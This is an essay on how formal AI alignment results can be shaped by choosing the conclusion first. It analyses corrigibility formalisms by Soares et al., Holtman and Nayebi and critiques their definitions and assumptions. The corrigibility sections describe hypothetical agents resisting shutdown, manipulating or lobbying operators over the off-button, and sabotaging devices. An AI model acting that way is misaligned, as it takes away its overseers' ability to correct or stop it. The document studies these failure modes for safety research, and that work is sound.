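# Conclusion-first formal research in AI alignment: how it goes wrong and what guards against it

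## What it means to start from the conclusion in formal research

AI alignment research studies how to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers and users intend. Some researchers describe an AI system in a mathematical model, define a property such as "safe" or "honest", and try to prove that every system of a certain kind has that property. Sometimes they instead start with a theorem they would find reassuring, for example that a system will always let its operators switch it off, and then look for definitions and assumptions under which the theorem holds.

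*Conclusion-first research* is formal work in which researchers choose the theorem or safety property they want, the *target result*, before anyone has settled the concepts in it. Most mathematicians who work on a conjecture also know what they hope to prove, but in conclusion-first research the terms in the target result can still change meaning during the work.

### Fermat's Last Theorem as a contrast

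Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat wrote in the margin of a book that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians looked for a proof for more than 350 years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* recounts how Andrew Wiles announced a proof in June 1993, a reviewer's question two months into the checking exposed a critical gap, and Wiles spent a year repairing it, partly with his former student Richard Taylor, before publishing in May 1995. The target result and its concepts had stayed the same throughout, so Wiles could repair the argument or give up, but he could not save the theorem by changing the meaning of "power".

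The computer-checked version of the proof shows this more exactly. In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic released a complete proof of the theorem, written by its model Claude in Lean, a programming language in which a machine checks every step of a proof. The code is 13 million lines long. The statement at the end takes a few lines and mentions only natural numbers, their order, addition and powers, as Asher (2026) points out in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*. Asher compared parts of the code with the papers behind it and found that some definitions in the middle differ. For example, the papers define a "modular" elliptic curve through several equivalent geometric properties, while the Lean code requires a function whose coefficients agree with certain numbers attached to the curve. Asher did not find a formal theorem in the code that connects the two descriptions.

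Changing the definition of "modular" would not change what Fermat's Last Theorem states, because the word does not occur in the theorem. Mathematicians can choose any definitions that make a proof work if those definitions are used only in the proof, but changing a definition used in the theorem changes what the theorem is about. In conclusion-first research, the definitions that researchers adjust are in the target result itself.

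It also matters who wrote the definitions. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written in Lean with Claude. He proved the statement that was already in Mathlib, the community library of formal mathematics. Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, counts the people who wrote that statement years earlier among the proof's real referees. Alignment has no similar set of agreed statements for "safe", "honest" or "corrigible" (disposed to accept correction and shutdown). Whoever tries to prove that a design is safe usually has to define "safe" too, while having a stake in whether the proof succeeds.

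### Five steps from idea to claim

A formal result about an informal idea depends on a chain of five steps:

1. The *intended concept* is the informal idea that the researcher cares about, such as safety.
2. The *definition* is the mathematical condition that stands in for it.
3. The *assumptions* are everything else the theorem takes as given about the system, its environment or its operators.
4. The *proof* derives the target result from the definition and the assumptions.
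5. The *reading* is what people then take the theorem to show about actual systems.

Nearly all the difficulty of Fermat's Last Theorem was in the proof, but in alignment the proof may be short and the difficulty spread over the other four steps.

Coretto (2026), who formalized five classical results in statistics, explains in *Statistical Theory in the Age of Machine-Assisted Mathematics* that the kernel, the small program at the core of a proof assistant, certifies only that the conclusion follows if the hypotheses hold. It does not check whether the formal statement expresses the informal claim, or whether the theorem assumes more than its source does. As *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) points out, a checked theorem about multiplication has value only if the formal definition of multiplication really describes multiplication. A researcher who cannot prove the desired conclusion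 honestly can therefore still change the definitions or assumptions until the proof goes through, and the kernel will accept the result.

### Carnap's standard for a good definition

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the best-known account of how a formal definition should relate to the idea it formalizes. He called replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one *explication*, and in 1950 he set four requirements for the new concept. It should be *similar* enough to the old one that people can use it in most of the same cases, though Carnap allowed considerable differences. It should be *exact*, with explicit rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be *fruitful*, which for Carnap meant useful for stating many general laws or theorems. It should also be *simple*, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that simplicity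 only decides between candidates that meet the other requirements.

In Carnap's own example, zoologists replaced the everyday concept of fish with a technical one, which he called Piscis. The two concepts do not even roughly coincide, but the zoologists preferred Piscis because it supports far more general statements about animals.

Carnap wanted an informal stage first, in which people make clear what they mean by the old concept by giving examples of what it should and should not cover. This stage produces no theorem, so a researcher in a hurry for one may be tempted to skip it. But without the examples, nobody can later check how far the formal definition has drifted from the old concept.

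Catarina Dutilh Novaes and Erich Reck, two philosophers who have re-examined explication, argue that similarity and fruitfulness pull against each other. A definition has to match the intended concept closely enough to be a definition of *that* concept. It also has to depart from it, or it would reveal nothing that people did not already know. They call this the paradox of adequate formalization and still think formalization well worth the trouble. (A referee suggested to them that "trade-off" would be a less dramatic word.)

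If a critic objects that a definition of safety leaves out part of what people mean by the word, a researcher who started from the conclusion can reply that Carnap permitted large departures from ordinary meaning for the sake of fruitfulness, and that the theorem shows the definition is fruitful. This reply is weak because Carnap expected a fruitful concept to support many general statements, and a single theorem that the researcher picked first and built the definition to deliver is poor evidence of that.

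### A worked example: information as squared correlation

In 2021 the alignment researcher John Wentworth told an invented story about how a plausible definition fails. Engineers at a telephone company must build a secure link for the military. The signal that an enemy can intercept must carry no information about the secret message, so the engineers need a way to measure information. They choose the squared correlation coefficient, which measures how well a straight line predicts one quantity from another. It is easy to calculate, and it equals zero whenever two quantities are independent. The engineers design the system so that message and signal have zero correlation. A few years later they learn that the enemy has been reading the messages.

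A small example shows how this can happen. Let the message X be −1, 0 or 1, each with probability 1/3, and let the enemy intercept Y = X². The average of X is 0. The product XY equals X³, whose average is (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0. The covariance of X and Y, which is the average of XY minus the product of their averages, is therefore 0, and so is the squared correlation. By the engineers' definition, the signal carries no information about the message. But Y reveals a good deal about X. An enemy who sees Y = 0 knows the whole message, and one who sees Y = 1 can rule out one of the three possibilities.

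Claude Shannon's *mutual information* catches the leak. It counts how many bits a person saves in communicating one variable to someone who already knows the other. Here Y is 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3, so the uncertainty about Y is

−(1/3) log₂(1/3) − (2/3) log₂(2/3) ≈ 0.92 bits.

Knowing X removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is about 0.92 bits. Mutual information is symmetric, so the enemy learns about 0.92 of the message's log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits.

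The correlation is zero, and Lean would accept the proof. The engineers made their mistake in the definition and carried it into their interpretation, where they took "zero correlation" to mean that the enemy learns nothing. They discovered the mistake only when the colonel complained.

Wentworth thinks the arguments for squared correlation were too weak to single it out. Exponentiating both variables before taking the squared correlation would give a different formula that passes the same tests. He borrows a comparison from Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, in which the intuitive arguments are like a set of equations and the definition is like a solution. If the equations have many solutions, there is little reason to expect the one somebody happened to pick to be the intended concept. By contrast, Shannon's argument about saved bits, with a couple of approximations, allows only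 one formula.

Mutual information also fits some cases badly. In the comments on the post, one reader proposed taking a large random number, applying a cryptographic hash (a scrambling function that nobody can feasibly reverse) to it and to the next number up, and then deleting the original number. The two outputs share a great deal of mutual information, yet nobody with limited computing power can find or use the link. So mutual information errs in the opposite direction from squared correlation, by counting information that nobody can get at instead of missing information that is there. Whether a definition is good enough depends on which theorem it has to support and in which direction it errs. Overcounting only makes engineers who want secrecy too cautious, but it would be a serious error for someone who wants to prove that a receiver *can* recover a message.

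### Why alignment researchers work in this order

The enemy in Wentworth's story is an optimizer that searches for any gap the definition leaves open. Alignment researchers expect a highly capable AI system to exploit gaps in any imperfect measure of good behaviour in a similar way. They also want assurance about systems that cannot be tested because they do not exist yet. A theorem seems to address both concerns, because it holds for everything that satisfies its assumptions, including systems nobody has built, and has no exceptions for an opponent to find. It is therefore natural for someone who needs such a guarantee to write it down first and then ask what would make it true.

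Prestige also plays a part. Shimi, who came to alignment from theoretical computer science, wrote in 2021 that mathematics looked more like real research to him than discussing concepts did, especially in a field with no agreed framework. He described two traps that follow from this.

Shimi called one of them obsessive formalization. The researcher rushes to a formula, starts studying it, and is so relieved to be doing mathematics again that he forgets to check whether it fits the idea. Shimi's example was his own formal account of goal-directedness, roughly the degree to which a system acts as if it pursues a goal. Wentworth pointed out that the definition was ad hoc, and their exchange led to Wentworth's post about the telephone engineers. Shimi had also argued at length that he could clarify the concept without looking at applications, and he later withdrew that as well.

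The other trap is to judge a conceptual task by the mathematical standards of sophistication, elegance and generality. Shimi thought that most useful clarifications in alignment needed little beyond graphs, probability distributions and some basic analysis, with the possible exception of infra-Bayesianism, which draws on measure theory and functional analysis. An elegant model is worse for this purpose if it drops a crucial detail of the concept, and generalizing beyond the cases that will come up is wasted effort.

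This is one researcher's report on his own habits, so we can't tell from it how common they are. But a reader of Wentworth's post described the same pattern among forum members. According to that reader, people write down some mathematics without examining the philosophy behind it, and are reluctant to question anything beautiful they have made. Shimi aimed his warning at people with mathematical training, and advised philosophers and social scientists to formalize more.

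### Whether arguments found afterwards count

A more general objection to starting from the conclusion does not depend on mathematics. Yudkowsky (2007), in *The Bottom Line*, imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp or a shiny surface are evidence about which box holds it. A clever arguer, hired by the higher bidder, the owner of box B, writes "And therefore, box B contains the diamond!" at the bottom of a sheet of paper, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B. Yudkowsky argues that these added lines cannot change how the conclusion is connected to the contents of the boxes, because the conclusion was already written. The sheet is evidence only of which owner paid more. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first and then writes down a probability of 85 percent, so the conclusion depends on the signs.

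On this view, a proof built to reach a chosen theorem would be worth no more than the choice. Readers of Yudkowsky's essay objected that mathematicians often work this way, and that Fermat's Last Theorem was stated centuries before anyone proved it. Experimenters, too, begin by stating a hypothesis. Others answered that an experimenter has yet to decide whether the hypothesis is true, whereas the clever arguer has already settled on the conclusion. The objectors' strongest reply was that experimenters can't control the result of a well-designed experiment, so even a person determined to confirm a false hypothesis will fail. One participant in the discussion named machine-verifiable proof as a format that the clever arguer cannot sabotage.

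When a theorem's statement is fixed, checking the proof guards against the author's wish to reach a particular conclusion. In 1908 a prize of 100,000 gold marks was offered for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and according to Anthropic it drew 621 incorrect attempts in the first year. Every entrant wanted the same conclusion, but their proofs still failed. This safeguard only partly protects conclusion-first research, because the author may also choose the definitions. If each entrant could have chosen what "power" meant in the theorem, many could have submitted a valid proof of some other statement. The same problem arises when the author of a safety theorem chooses what "safe" means, unless something outside the proof, such as a set of examples the author accepted beforehand, could have forced the author to give up the theorem.

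Yudkowsky meant his argument as a caution for one's own thinking and warned against using it to dismiss other people's conclusions. The same applies to formal work. If a researcher began with the theorem, critics have reason to examine the definition and the assumptions closely, but they still have to find a fault in them.

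## How a wanted theorem shapes definitions

Since at least 2015, alignment researchers have wanted a theorem showing that a capable AI system pursuing a goal will still let its operators switch it off. They call this property corrigibility. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) listed requirements for it in *Corrigibility* but could not find a design that met them. Koen Holtman and Aran Nayebi later each published a design with proofs. All of them use the word "corrigibility" and nearly the same requirements, so a reader can compare what each meant by it.

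### The shutdown problem

A system that maximizes a *utility function*, a numerical score for outcomes, can usually score more if it keeps running, so it has an incentive to stop people from switching it off and to deceive anyone who might change its goals. Soares and colleagues called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction in at least four ways. It lets its programmers alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It does not manipulate or deceive them. It tends to repair broken safety measures, such as a shutdown button, or at least reports the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it builds new subsystems or rewrites itself.

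One obvious way to keep an agent from resisting shutdown is to subtract points for deception, for blocking the shutdown button and for building new agents without one. "Corrigibility" (2015) calls such penalties generally unsatisfactory. An agent that still gains from misleading its programmers will search for ways to do so that the formal definition of "deception" misses, and the paper considers it a mistake to build a system that runs such a search, even if the search is expected to fail. It compares adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. The paper instead aims for an agent that never has an incentive to mislead its programmers.

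To make progress they shrank the problem. In their model the agent takes an action, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent sees which they did and takes a final action. The programmers have a normal utility function U_N, a first and possibly flawed attempt to write down their goals, and a shutdown utility function U_S, which rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one utility function U that meets five desiderata:

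1. U rewards shutting down if the programmers press the button.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself or to cause a press in some other way.
4. U rewards building sub-agents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes U_N.

"Corrigibility" offers the five desiderata as a minimum, and Soares et al. wrote in it that they were "not yet sure what corrigible behavior entails." The list omits several parts of the informal notion. It doesn't require the agent to repair a broken button or report the fault, shutdown is the only kind of correction it covers, and it addresses deception only where it affects button presses. Soares et al. described this as a small model for beginning to understand corrigibility and said they did not expect to attach such buttons to real agents.

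### How much to pay for shutting down

The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, where U_S gives a fixed utility c for shutting down and less for anything else. Theorem 1 concerns an action that loses the agent some utility but makes a press less likely. If c is low enough, the agent will prefer this action to the default one. By Theorem 2, if c is high enough, the agent will accept a loss of utility to make a press more likely.

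In an invented example, an agent's default action earns 10 points if nobody presses the button and c points if somebody does, and the chance of a press is 50 percent. The agent can give up 1 of the 10 points to distract the programmers, which cuts that chance to 10 percent. If c = 0, the default action is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 points on average and the distraction 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, so the agent distracts them. It prefers to do so until c reaches 7.75. Suppose the agent can also give up 1 point to alarm the programmers, which raises the chance of a press to 90 percent. It prefers that once c exceeds 10.25, so it leaves the programmers alone only if c is between 7.75 and 10.25. If the agent has to give up only 0.1 points to manipulate them, the safe range shrinks to between 9.775 and 10.025. An agent with too high a c might even do deliberate harm to get people to press the button.

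In this simple setting, c could equal the highest U_N score available without a press, which is 10 in the example. But the right value changes with the agent's prospects, so an agent that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery has a new reason to avoid shutdown.

### Utility indifference and its failures

*Utility indifference*, a technique of Armstrong's, recalculates the balance as the agent's prospects change. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent receives U_S after a press plus a correction that depends on its first action a₁:

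f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press; a₁] − E[U_S | press; a₁]

E stands for expected value. Adding the expected U_N makes up for what the agent would have scored without a press, and subtracting the expected U_S removes any gain from causing one. The agent then expects the same score whether or not the button is pressed. It provably shuts down after a press and will not give up any of its expected score, however little, to change the chance of one.

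Such an agent will not make any extra effort to stay stoppable either, which violates desideratum 4. In the paper's example, the agent writes software for construction machinery. If a version that halts on command takes slightly more effort, the agent leaves out the halting feature, however dangerous unstoppable machinery would be, because the correction makes up for any loss under U_S.

Utility indifference also breaks desiderata 2 and 3. Before the press, the agent acts as if it were certain that no press will come, so it gains by making presses coincide with bad news. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 points on heads and nothing on tails. If the agent only watches, its expected score is 5. If it builds an arm that presses the button on tails, "no press" can happen only on heads, and its expected score becomes 10, so it builds the arm. By the same calculation, it would remove an arm that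 pressed the button on heads.

Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was still unsolved. They also saw that desiderata 4 and 5 conflict, since an agent that behaves exactly like a U_N-maximizer before the shutdown button is pressed cannot also spend effort on staying stoppable. They could have weakened desideratum 4 and declared utility indifference a success, but they reported the failure and questioned how to formalize the desiderata.

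When readers discussed the paper online, some proposed repairs. One of its authors thought such a repair seemed to meet all five desiderata and asked whether anyone could find a flaw, adding that he and his colleagues had taken a while to notice the coin problem in their own first version. Another participant found one. Suppose someone offers the agent a deal in which it gives up 1 point now and gets 2 back if its internal record reads "no press". The programmers do press the button, so the agent loses its point. But the repaired utility function also counts what the agent would have earned if the record had read "no press", which is −1 + 2 = 1, so the agent takes the deal. The author accepted the objection.

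Even a flawless formal version would cover little of the informal notion. A later critic pointed out that an agent indifferent to its shutdown button might still release a bioweapon to stop people from interfering with it in other ways. The critic thought the desired properties depended on one another, and compared working on them separately to building an animal by making each organ and then assembling them.

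### Holtman's safety layer

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020, first written in 2019), Holtman adopted the five desiderata and described a layer that makes a utility-maximizing agent corrigible "in a large set of non-hostile universes". His running example is an agent that runs a car factory. It earns 2 points for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car until people press a button to end petrol production, after which it loses 2 points for each petrol car. If the agent doesn't intervene, people press the button at the end of the sixth time step. The agent can also build nine petrol cars instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later.

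An ordinary reward maximizer lobbies to delay the press of its shutdown button. When the button is pressed, Holtman's agent receives a correction equal to the value it could have expected under its normal reward minus the value it can expect under its shutdown reward. In the basic simulations this agent never lobbied, even when lobbying once could have moved the press by five time steps. In other runs an outsider offered it extra petrol cars for giving up the correction, and the agent, foreseeing that it would accept, sometimes lobbied before it took the bribe.

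Holtman attributed part of the trouble with desideratum 4 to the 2015 model, in which nothing in the world could alter the agent's utility function, so the agent had no reason to protect it. He put the reward function inside the simulated world. In his model, an agent that foresees losing its reward function expects a lower score by that function, so it usually acts to preserve it, including the part that governs shutdown.

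This did not make the agent look after the equipment it would need after a button press. In one simulation, it would not give up a single car to save its ability to build electric cars. Holtman therefore added a sixth desideratum, that the agent should maintain whatever it needs for shutdown to be minimally successful, and a penalty of 10,000 points in any situation where a shutdown-following agent could achieve too little. The agent then gave up the car. It also chose a second assembly line that could receive a stop signal over one that could not, whereas before it had been indifferent.

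The penalty changed the meaning of desideratum 5. In the 2015 version, the agent was to maximize U_N before the button was pressed. In Holtman's formal version, it behaves like an agent whose reward is the normal one plus the penalty, and he notes that this may differ slightly from the original. This is a reasonable way to ease the conflict between desiderata 4 and 5, but it alters the target result. The change also brings back the weakness that Soares and colleagues saw in penalties. In Holtman's example, a sub-agent builds only petrol engines. The shutdown reward counts finished cars, so nothing in it discourages the agent from making that sub-agent unstoppable.

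His formal proofs cover desiderata 1 and 5. In them he assumes that the agent's best actions keep its reward function intact, and that neither the rewards nor the physics of the world depend on which reward function the agent carries. For desiderata 2 and 3 he relies on engineering. In simulation, the agent left the button alone when tampering with it cut production in that time step by 1 percent, but pressed or disabled it when tampering raised production by 1 percent. Designers must therefore ensure that tampering lowers production and that the normal reward contains no separate incentive to tamper. For desideratum 4 he proves that the agent has an incentive to keep the shutdown part of its reward function, but he assumes that advanced agents will generally avoid building unstoppable sub-agents for smaller tasks.

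Holtman handled one of these assumptions especially well. His proof required assuming that the world's physics does not depend on which reward function the agent carries, so he asked what an agent might do if this were false. He found that it would gain by building a device that sabotages an agent carrying the pure shutdown reward. The real agent carries the combined reward and would never trigger the device, but the device lowers the shutdown value that the correction subtracts, which raises the agent's compensation. Holtman called this virtual self-sabotage and designed an improved agent whose proof does not need the assumption. He also reported that an agent can meet all six desiderata and still do some lobbying "for other reasons".

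### The argument over the word "corrigible"

In 2021 Holtman linked to his paper in an online post about the different meanings of corrigibility, and two alignment researchers objected to the abstract. Yudkowsky had not read the paper, but he said he would be very surprised if it fulfilled the abstract's large claims, and he warned readers not to take them at face value. Alex Turner had read about six pages and gave detailed reasons for his objection.

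Turner thought that Holtman wrote "an agent is corrigible" where he meant that an agent has a formal property which might correspond to corrigible behaviour in some situations. (In his own work on power-seeking, Turner wrote the formal quantity in capitals to distinguish it from the informal concept.) The formal property also depends on identifying the event "button pressed" in the agent's model of the world, which nobody knows how to do robustly for an advanced system. Turner regarded indifference to the button as necessary for corrigibility but far from sufficient. He thought it would be a breakthrough if Holtman could stop any utility maximizer from resisting its operators while it still did useful work, but Holtman would have to define such a result before proving it, and Turner did not know how to begin defining it.

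Holtman replied that Turner's description of the paper was broadly correct and asked why anyone would expect something else. As mathematical papers normally do, his defined some properties, constructed an object and proved that it has those properties under stated conditions. The abstract mentions non-hostile universes, and much of the 35-page paper explores the limits of the guarantees. He used "corrigible" as shorthand for meeting the six desiderata, and in 2019 he assumed readers would connect the word with the 2015 list. He later found that people meant very different things by it and mostly stopped using it in technical papers. He thought his critics wanted proofs of perfect safety under all circumstances, which nobody can supply.

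They also disagreed about engineering. Turner asked how an agent would distinguish a person pressing the button from a rock falling on it. Holtman's design stops the agent whatever presses the button, and he would rather risk an accidental stop than trust a learned classifier in an emergency. He suggested testing an agent thoroughly and then keeping its surroundings close to the test conditions, as one might inside a closed factory. Turner answered that people might not survive testing such a system.

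Turner then explained that he had been judging the abstract, not the paper's contribution. He read the abstract as a claim about how "arbitrarily advanced utility maximizing agents" would behave once deployed. He offered a milder paraphrase, that the layer significantly increases the probability that such agents will not resist correction, and Holtman agreed that he had meant this.

That answer weakens Holtman's defence. It is normal to use an ordinary word for a defined property, and he stated his conditions openly, but none of his theorems shows that real agents are less likely to resist. Showing that takes a separate argument that real agents resemble the model, and Turner's questions about rocks and world models are about that argument. Holtman also told Turner he had proved that his agent meets all six desiderata, although in the paper two of them depend on making tampering expensive.

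### Nayebi's five utility terms

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) starts from the same five desiderata. The workshop version, published in February 2026, presents "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game", a model in which an AI assistant can act at once, wait for a human's decision or switch itself off. Nayebi's online summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, describes the work as addressing the "decade-long open question" from 2015.

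The assistant maximizes a weighted sum of five terms. In the table, the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1, and the task reward is assumed to lie between −B and B, with B = 1.

| Term | What it scores | Weight | Largest possible swing |
|---|---|---|---|
| U₁, deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting or switching off | 7 | 14 |
| U₂, switch access | 0 if the off-switch works as well as before, down to −1 | 5 | 5 |
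| U₃, truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 4 | 8 |
| U₄, low impact | 0 if the assistant leaves other options unchanged, down to −1 | 3 | 3 |
| U₅, task reward | from −1 to +1 | 1 | 2 |

Nayebi requires the weights α₁ to α₅ to decrease and to satisfy three further conditions:

- α₁ > α₃ + ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₃ > ½α₄ + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/|c_min|)α₅

The constant c_min lies between −1 and 0 and sets how heavily impact must weigh against the task reward. With c_min = −1, the example weights pass, since 7 > 6.5, 4 > 2.5 and 3 > 2.

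The optimal assistant waits for the human whenever it can (Theorem 1). Waiting instead of acting or switching off raises U₁ from −1 to +1, which adds 14 points. Truthfulness, impact and task reward together can change the total by at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13 points. Waiting therefore scores higher whatever the task is and however poor the human's judgement.

Most of this conclusion was already in the definition. U₁ rewards the assistant for waiting, and the theorem shows that the assistant will wait if the reward is large enough. If U₁ instead gave +1 for acting without permission and −1 for the other two moves, the same weights would make the optimal assistant never wait. The problem in 2015 was to find a utility function that would produce deference without rewarding it directly. Nayebi rewards it directly, much as in the penalty schemes that Soares and colleagues rejected. They objected that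 an agent would look for behaviour the penalty fails to describe, but Nayebi's assistant has only three possible moves, so there is no such behaviour for it to find.

In the approach's defence, designers are entitled to write their priorities into a system, and it is useful to know how large the weights must be to stop lower priorities from outweighing higher ones. The hard part is then building a real system that can tell whether it has truly waited, or whether the switch still works. Nayebi says much the same in the first version, and calls what remains an ordinary machine-learning task of data coverage and generalization. Soares and colleagues would hardly have called it ordinary, because they expected a capable agent to find gaps such as errors in those judgements.

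Nayebi answers some likely objections in the workshop version. An assistant could mislead people with true statements, but he argues that U₄ blocks this where it would lead to irreversible outcomes. An assistant might also keep adding ways to be switched off, but U₂ rewards preserving existing access, not increasing it.

He also motivates the five terms with an impossibility result. No single reward function can satisfy all five desiderata in every environment that contains a shutdown action, certain catastrophic states and an action that replaces all later rewards with a very large constant. He thinks separate terms with large gaps between their weights avoid this problem. But the assistant still maximizes one number, the weighted sum, so separating the terms cannot alone explain how the problem is avoided. The single-step off-switch game also leaves out the action that replaces later rewards.

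### A switch-access term that was always zero

The first version of the paper contains a clearer case of a definition that made a theorem too easy. To express desideratum 2, Nayebi defined a shutdown region as every state that results when the assistant switches itself off, or when it waits and the human chooses OFF. He then counted the switch as working if waiting, followed by a human OFF, leads into that region, which is always true by the region's definition. If someone had cut the switch's wire and the assistant kept running after the human chose OFF, it would still count as shut down.

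The switch therefore "works" in every state, and U₂ is always 0. Theorem 1 includes the claim that the optimal assistant keeps U₂ at 0. In this version, a proof checker would accept that claim, but it is a *vacuous statement*, meaning that it is true whatever the assistant does.

In the workshop version, Nayebi repaired the definition. Each state now records whether the assistant is on or off, and the shutdown region consists of the states in which it is off, so a cut wire counts as a broken switch. The theorem and its conditions on the weights stayed the same. The condition on α₁ leaves out α₂, an omission that was harmless while U₂ was always 0. But U₂ can now fall to −1. This raises the total that could count against waiting from 13 to 18, which is more than the 14 points that waiting gains.

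The assistant still waits, but the condition on α₁ does not capture the reason. Silence counts as truthful, so the assistant can always wait without losing the points for truthfulness. Waiting in silence scores at least 7 − 5 + 4 − 3 − 1 = 2, and any other move scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2.

The claim about switch access is harder to fix. Suppose the proposed action would break the switch and the human approves it. The assistant still does best by waiting, but U₂ is −1 once the action goes ahead. To exclude this case, the theorem needs a further assumption about the available actions. While U₂ was always 0, no example could violate the claim, so nobody could have discovered the need for this assumption by checking examples.

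### What Nayebi's other theorems add

Theorem 2 goes beyond what U₁ contains by covering an assistant whose learned utility function and planning are both imperfect. It limits the chance that the assistant lies, fails to wait or has a measurable impact to at most C × ε, where ε is the planning shortfall plus four times the largest error in the learned utility. With the example weights, C is 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 7/3, so guaranteeing a chance of failure below 1 percent requires ε below about 0.0043, on a scale where total scores run from −20 to 12. A designer can use this to estimate how accurate a learned system has to be. However, the theorem restricts the *largest* error over all possible histories, while the abstract refers to mean-squared error, and a system can be accurate on average but badly wrong in rare cases.

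Theorem 3 extends the guarantee to assistants that act over many rounds and create new agents. The definitions guarantee Desideratum 4, which utility indifference failed, because the action that creates a new agent is defined to copy the parent's values into it.

The theorem also requires the safety margins, which are 1, 3 and 1 for the example weights, to exceed 2 × B_max × γ/(1 − γ). B_max is the sum of the weights, with the last one multiplied by B, and equals 20 here. The discount factor γ is the value of a reward next round relative to the same reward now. The example weights require γ to be below 1/41, and any weights that satisfy the paper's conditions require it to be below 1/11. Holtman's simulated agents used 0.9. Theorem 3 therefore covers only assistants that almost ignore the future, even though the incentive to resist shutdown comes mostly from what an agent could achieve later.

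Even for those assistants, the guarantee weakens quickly. The bound on the probability of failure contains a factor that grows with every round, and over ten rounds with γ below 1/11, that factor exceeds two billion. The bound is therefore informative only if the learned utility and the planning are almost perfect. Nayebi also proves a condition under which the assistant benefits people over many rounds, and notes that it has content only if the lowest expected task reward is at least B. But B is the highest possible reward, so the condition can hold only if the task always goes perfectly, and even then it allows no error.

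Nayebi's undecidability result does not depend on how he defined deference. He proves that no algorithm can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility, because such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary computer program ever stops. The same argument works for almost any kind of bad behaviour, so it cannot help anyone choose a definition of corrigibility. The result matters if attackers can overwrite the assistant's values, since nobody could then certify that every altered agent will stay corrigible forever. Nayebi shows that checking a limited number of steps is feasible, even without revealing the agent's internal details, but an auditor who does this still has to decide what counts as a violation.

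## How assumptions can carry the conclusion

Readers may learn little from a safety theorem, even if all its definitions are sound, when one of its assumptions already contains the result. Such an assumption is hard to identify because every valid proof draws its conclusion from its premises. A critic needs a way to distinguish a premise that supports the conclusion from one that only restates it.

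### Rushby's tests for begging the question

In the eleventh century Anselm of Canterbury tried to prove that God exists. He argued that people can conceive of something so great that nothing is greater. If that thing did not exist in reality, they could conceive of something greater, a thing just like it that does exist. He concluded that it exists in reality and that it is God.

In *A Mechanically Assisted Examination of Vacuity and Question Begging* (2020), the computer scientist John Rushby reports that he entered several modern versions of this argument into PVS, a system engineers normally use to verify software and hardware, and that the versions are valid. He then looked for a *question-begging premise*, an assumption that, given the other premises, already amounts to the conclusion. Call the conclusion C, the suspect premise Q and the other premises P. Rushby proposed three tests.

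A premise Q begs the question *strictly* if it is equivalent to the conclusion C once the other premises P are granted. In Paul Oppenheimer and Edward Zalta's version of Anselm's argument for God's existence, Q is the premise that for anything that does not exist in reality, there is something greater. P includes the rule that of any two different beings, one is greater than the other. Q implies the conclusion because nothing is greater than the greatest being, so that being must exist. The conclusion also implies Q, because if the greatest being exists, anything that does not exist is a different being, and the greatest being is greater than it. Q can be restated as the claim that if nothing is greater than a being, that being exists, which is very nearly what Anselm wanted to prove.

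Q begs the question *weakly* if it becomes equivalent to C after a small addition to P. Günther Eder and Esther Ramharter wrote a version of the argument that puts no conditions on "greater than". Its premises hold even if the beings are the natural numbers and none of them is greater than any other. C no longer implies Q in this version, but it does again if the rule about any two beings is added back. Rushby warns that an ingenious critic can always find some addition that works, so people have to judge whether the addition is harmless.

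Eder and Ramharter also tried a different premise, that whatever exists in reality is greater than whatever does not. It passes both of these tests. Rushby ran the proof without this premise and let PVS carry out the routine steps. One formula remained to be proved, and when he had PVS generalize it, he got Eder and Ramharter's premise. He says that a premise begs the question *indirectly*, and looks reverse-engineered, if it supplies exactly what a key step needs and the steps before it are routine.

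Eder and Ramharter had already rejected this kind of charge, because the premises of any valid argument contain its conclusion. "Logic cannot pull a rabbit out of the hat," they wrote. Rushby agrees, but he thinks readers lose interest in an argument once they see that its conclusion was barely hidden. He also admits that his tests flag reasonable premises. In some versions of the ontological argument, the bare claim that there is something than which nothing is greater counts as strictly question-begging, though the argument could not start without it. He would not object to a premise if its author had reasons to believe it apart from its use in the proof. A critic of a safety theorem can likewise ask whether anyone who did not want the theorem would have believed each of its assumptions.

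### Chameleon models

In *Camaleones* (2014), Stanford finance professor Paul Pfleiderer observes that a reasonably skilled economic theorist can produce a model for a very wide range of results by working backwards from the result to the assumptions. He compares this to an empirical researcher keeping only the data that support a favoured result. Theorists may do it without noticing, because they can defend almost any assumption as a simplification that keeps the model manageable. Pfleiderer was more concerned, though, with what happens to convenient assumptions after publication.

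Pfleiderer does not object to reverse engineering in itself. In 1958 Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller identified the assumptions needed for a company's mix of debt and equity not to matter. Their result is useful because it also shows what could make the mix matter.

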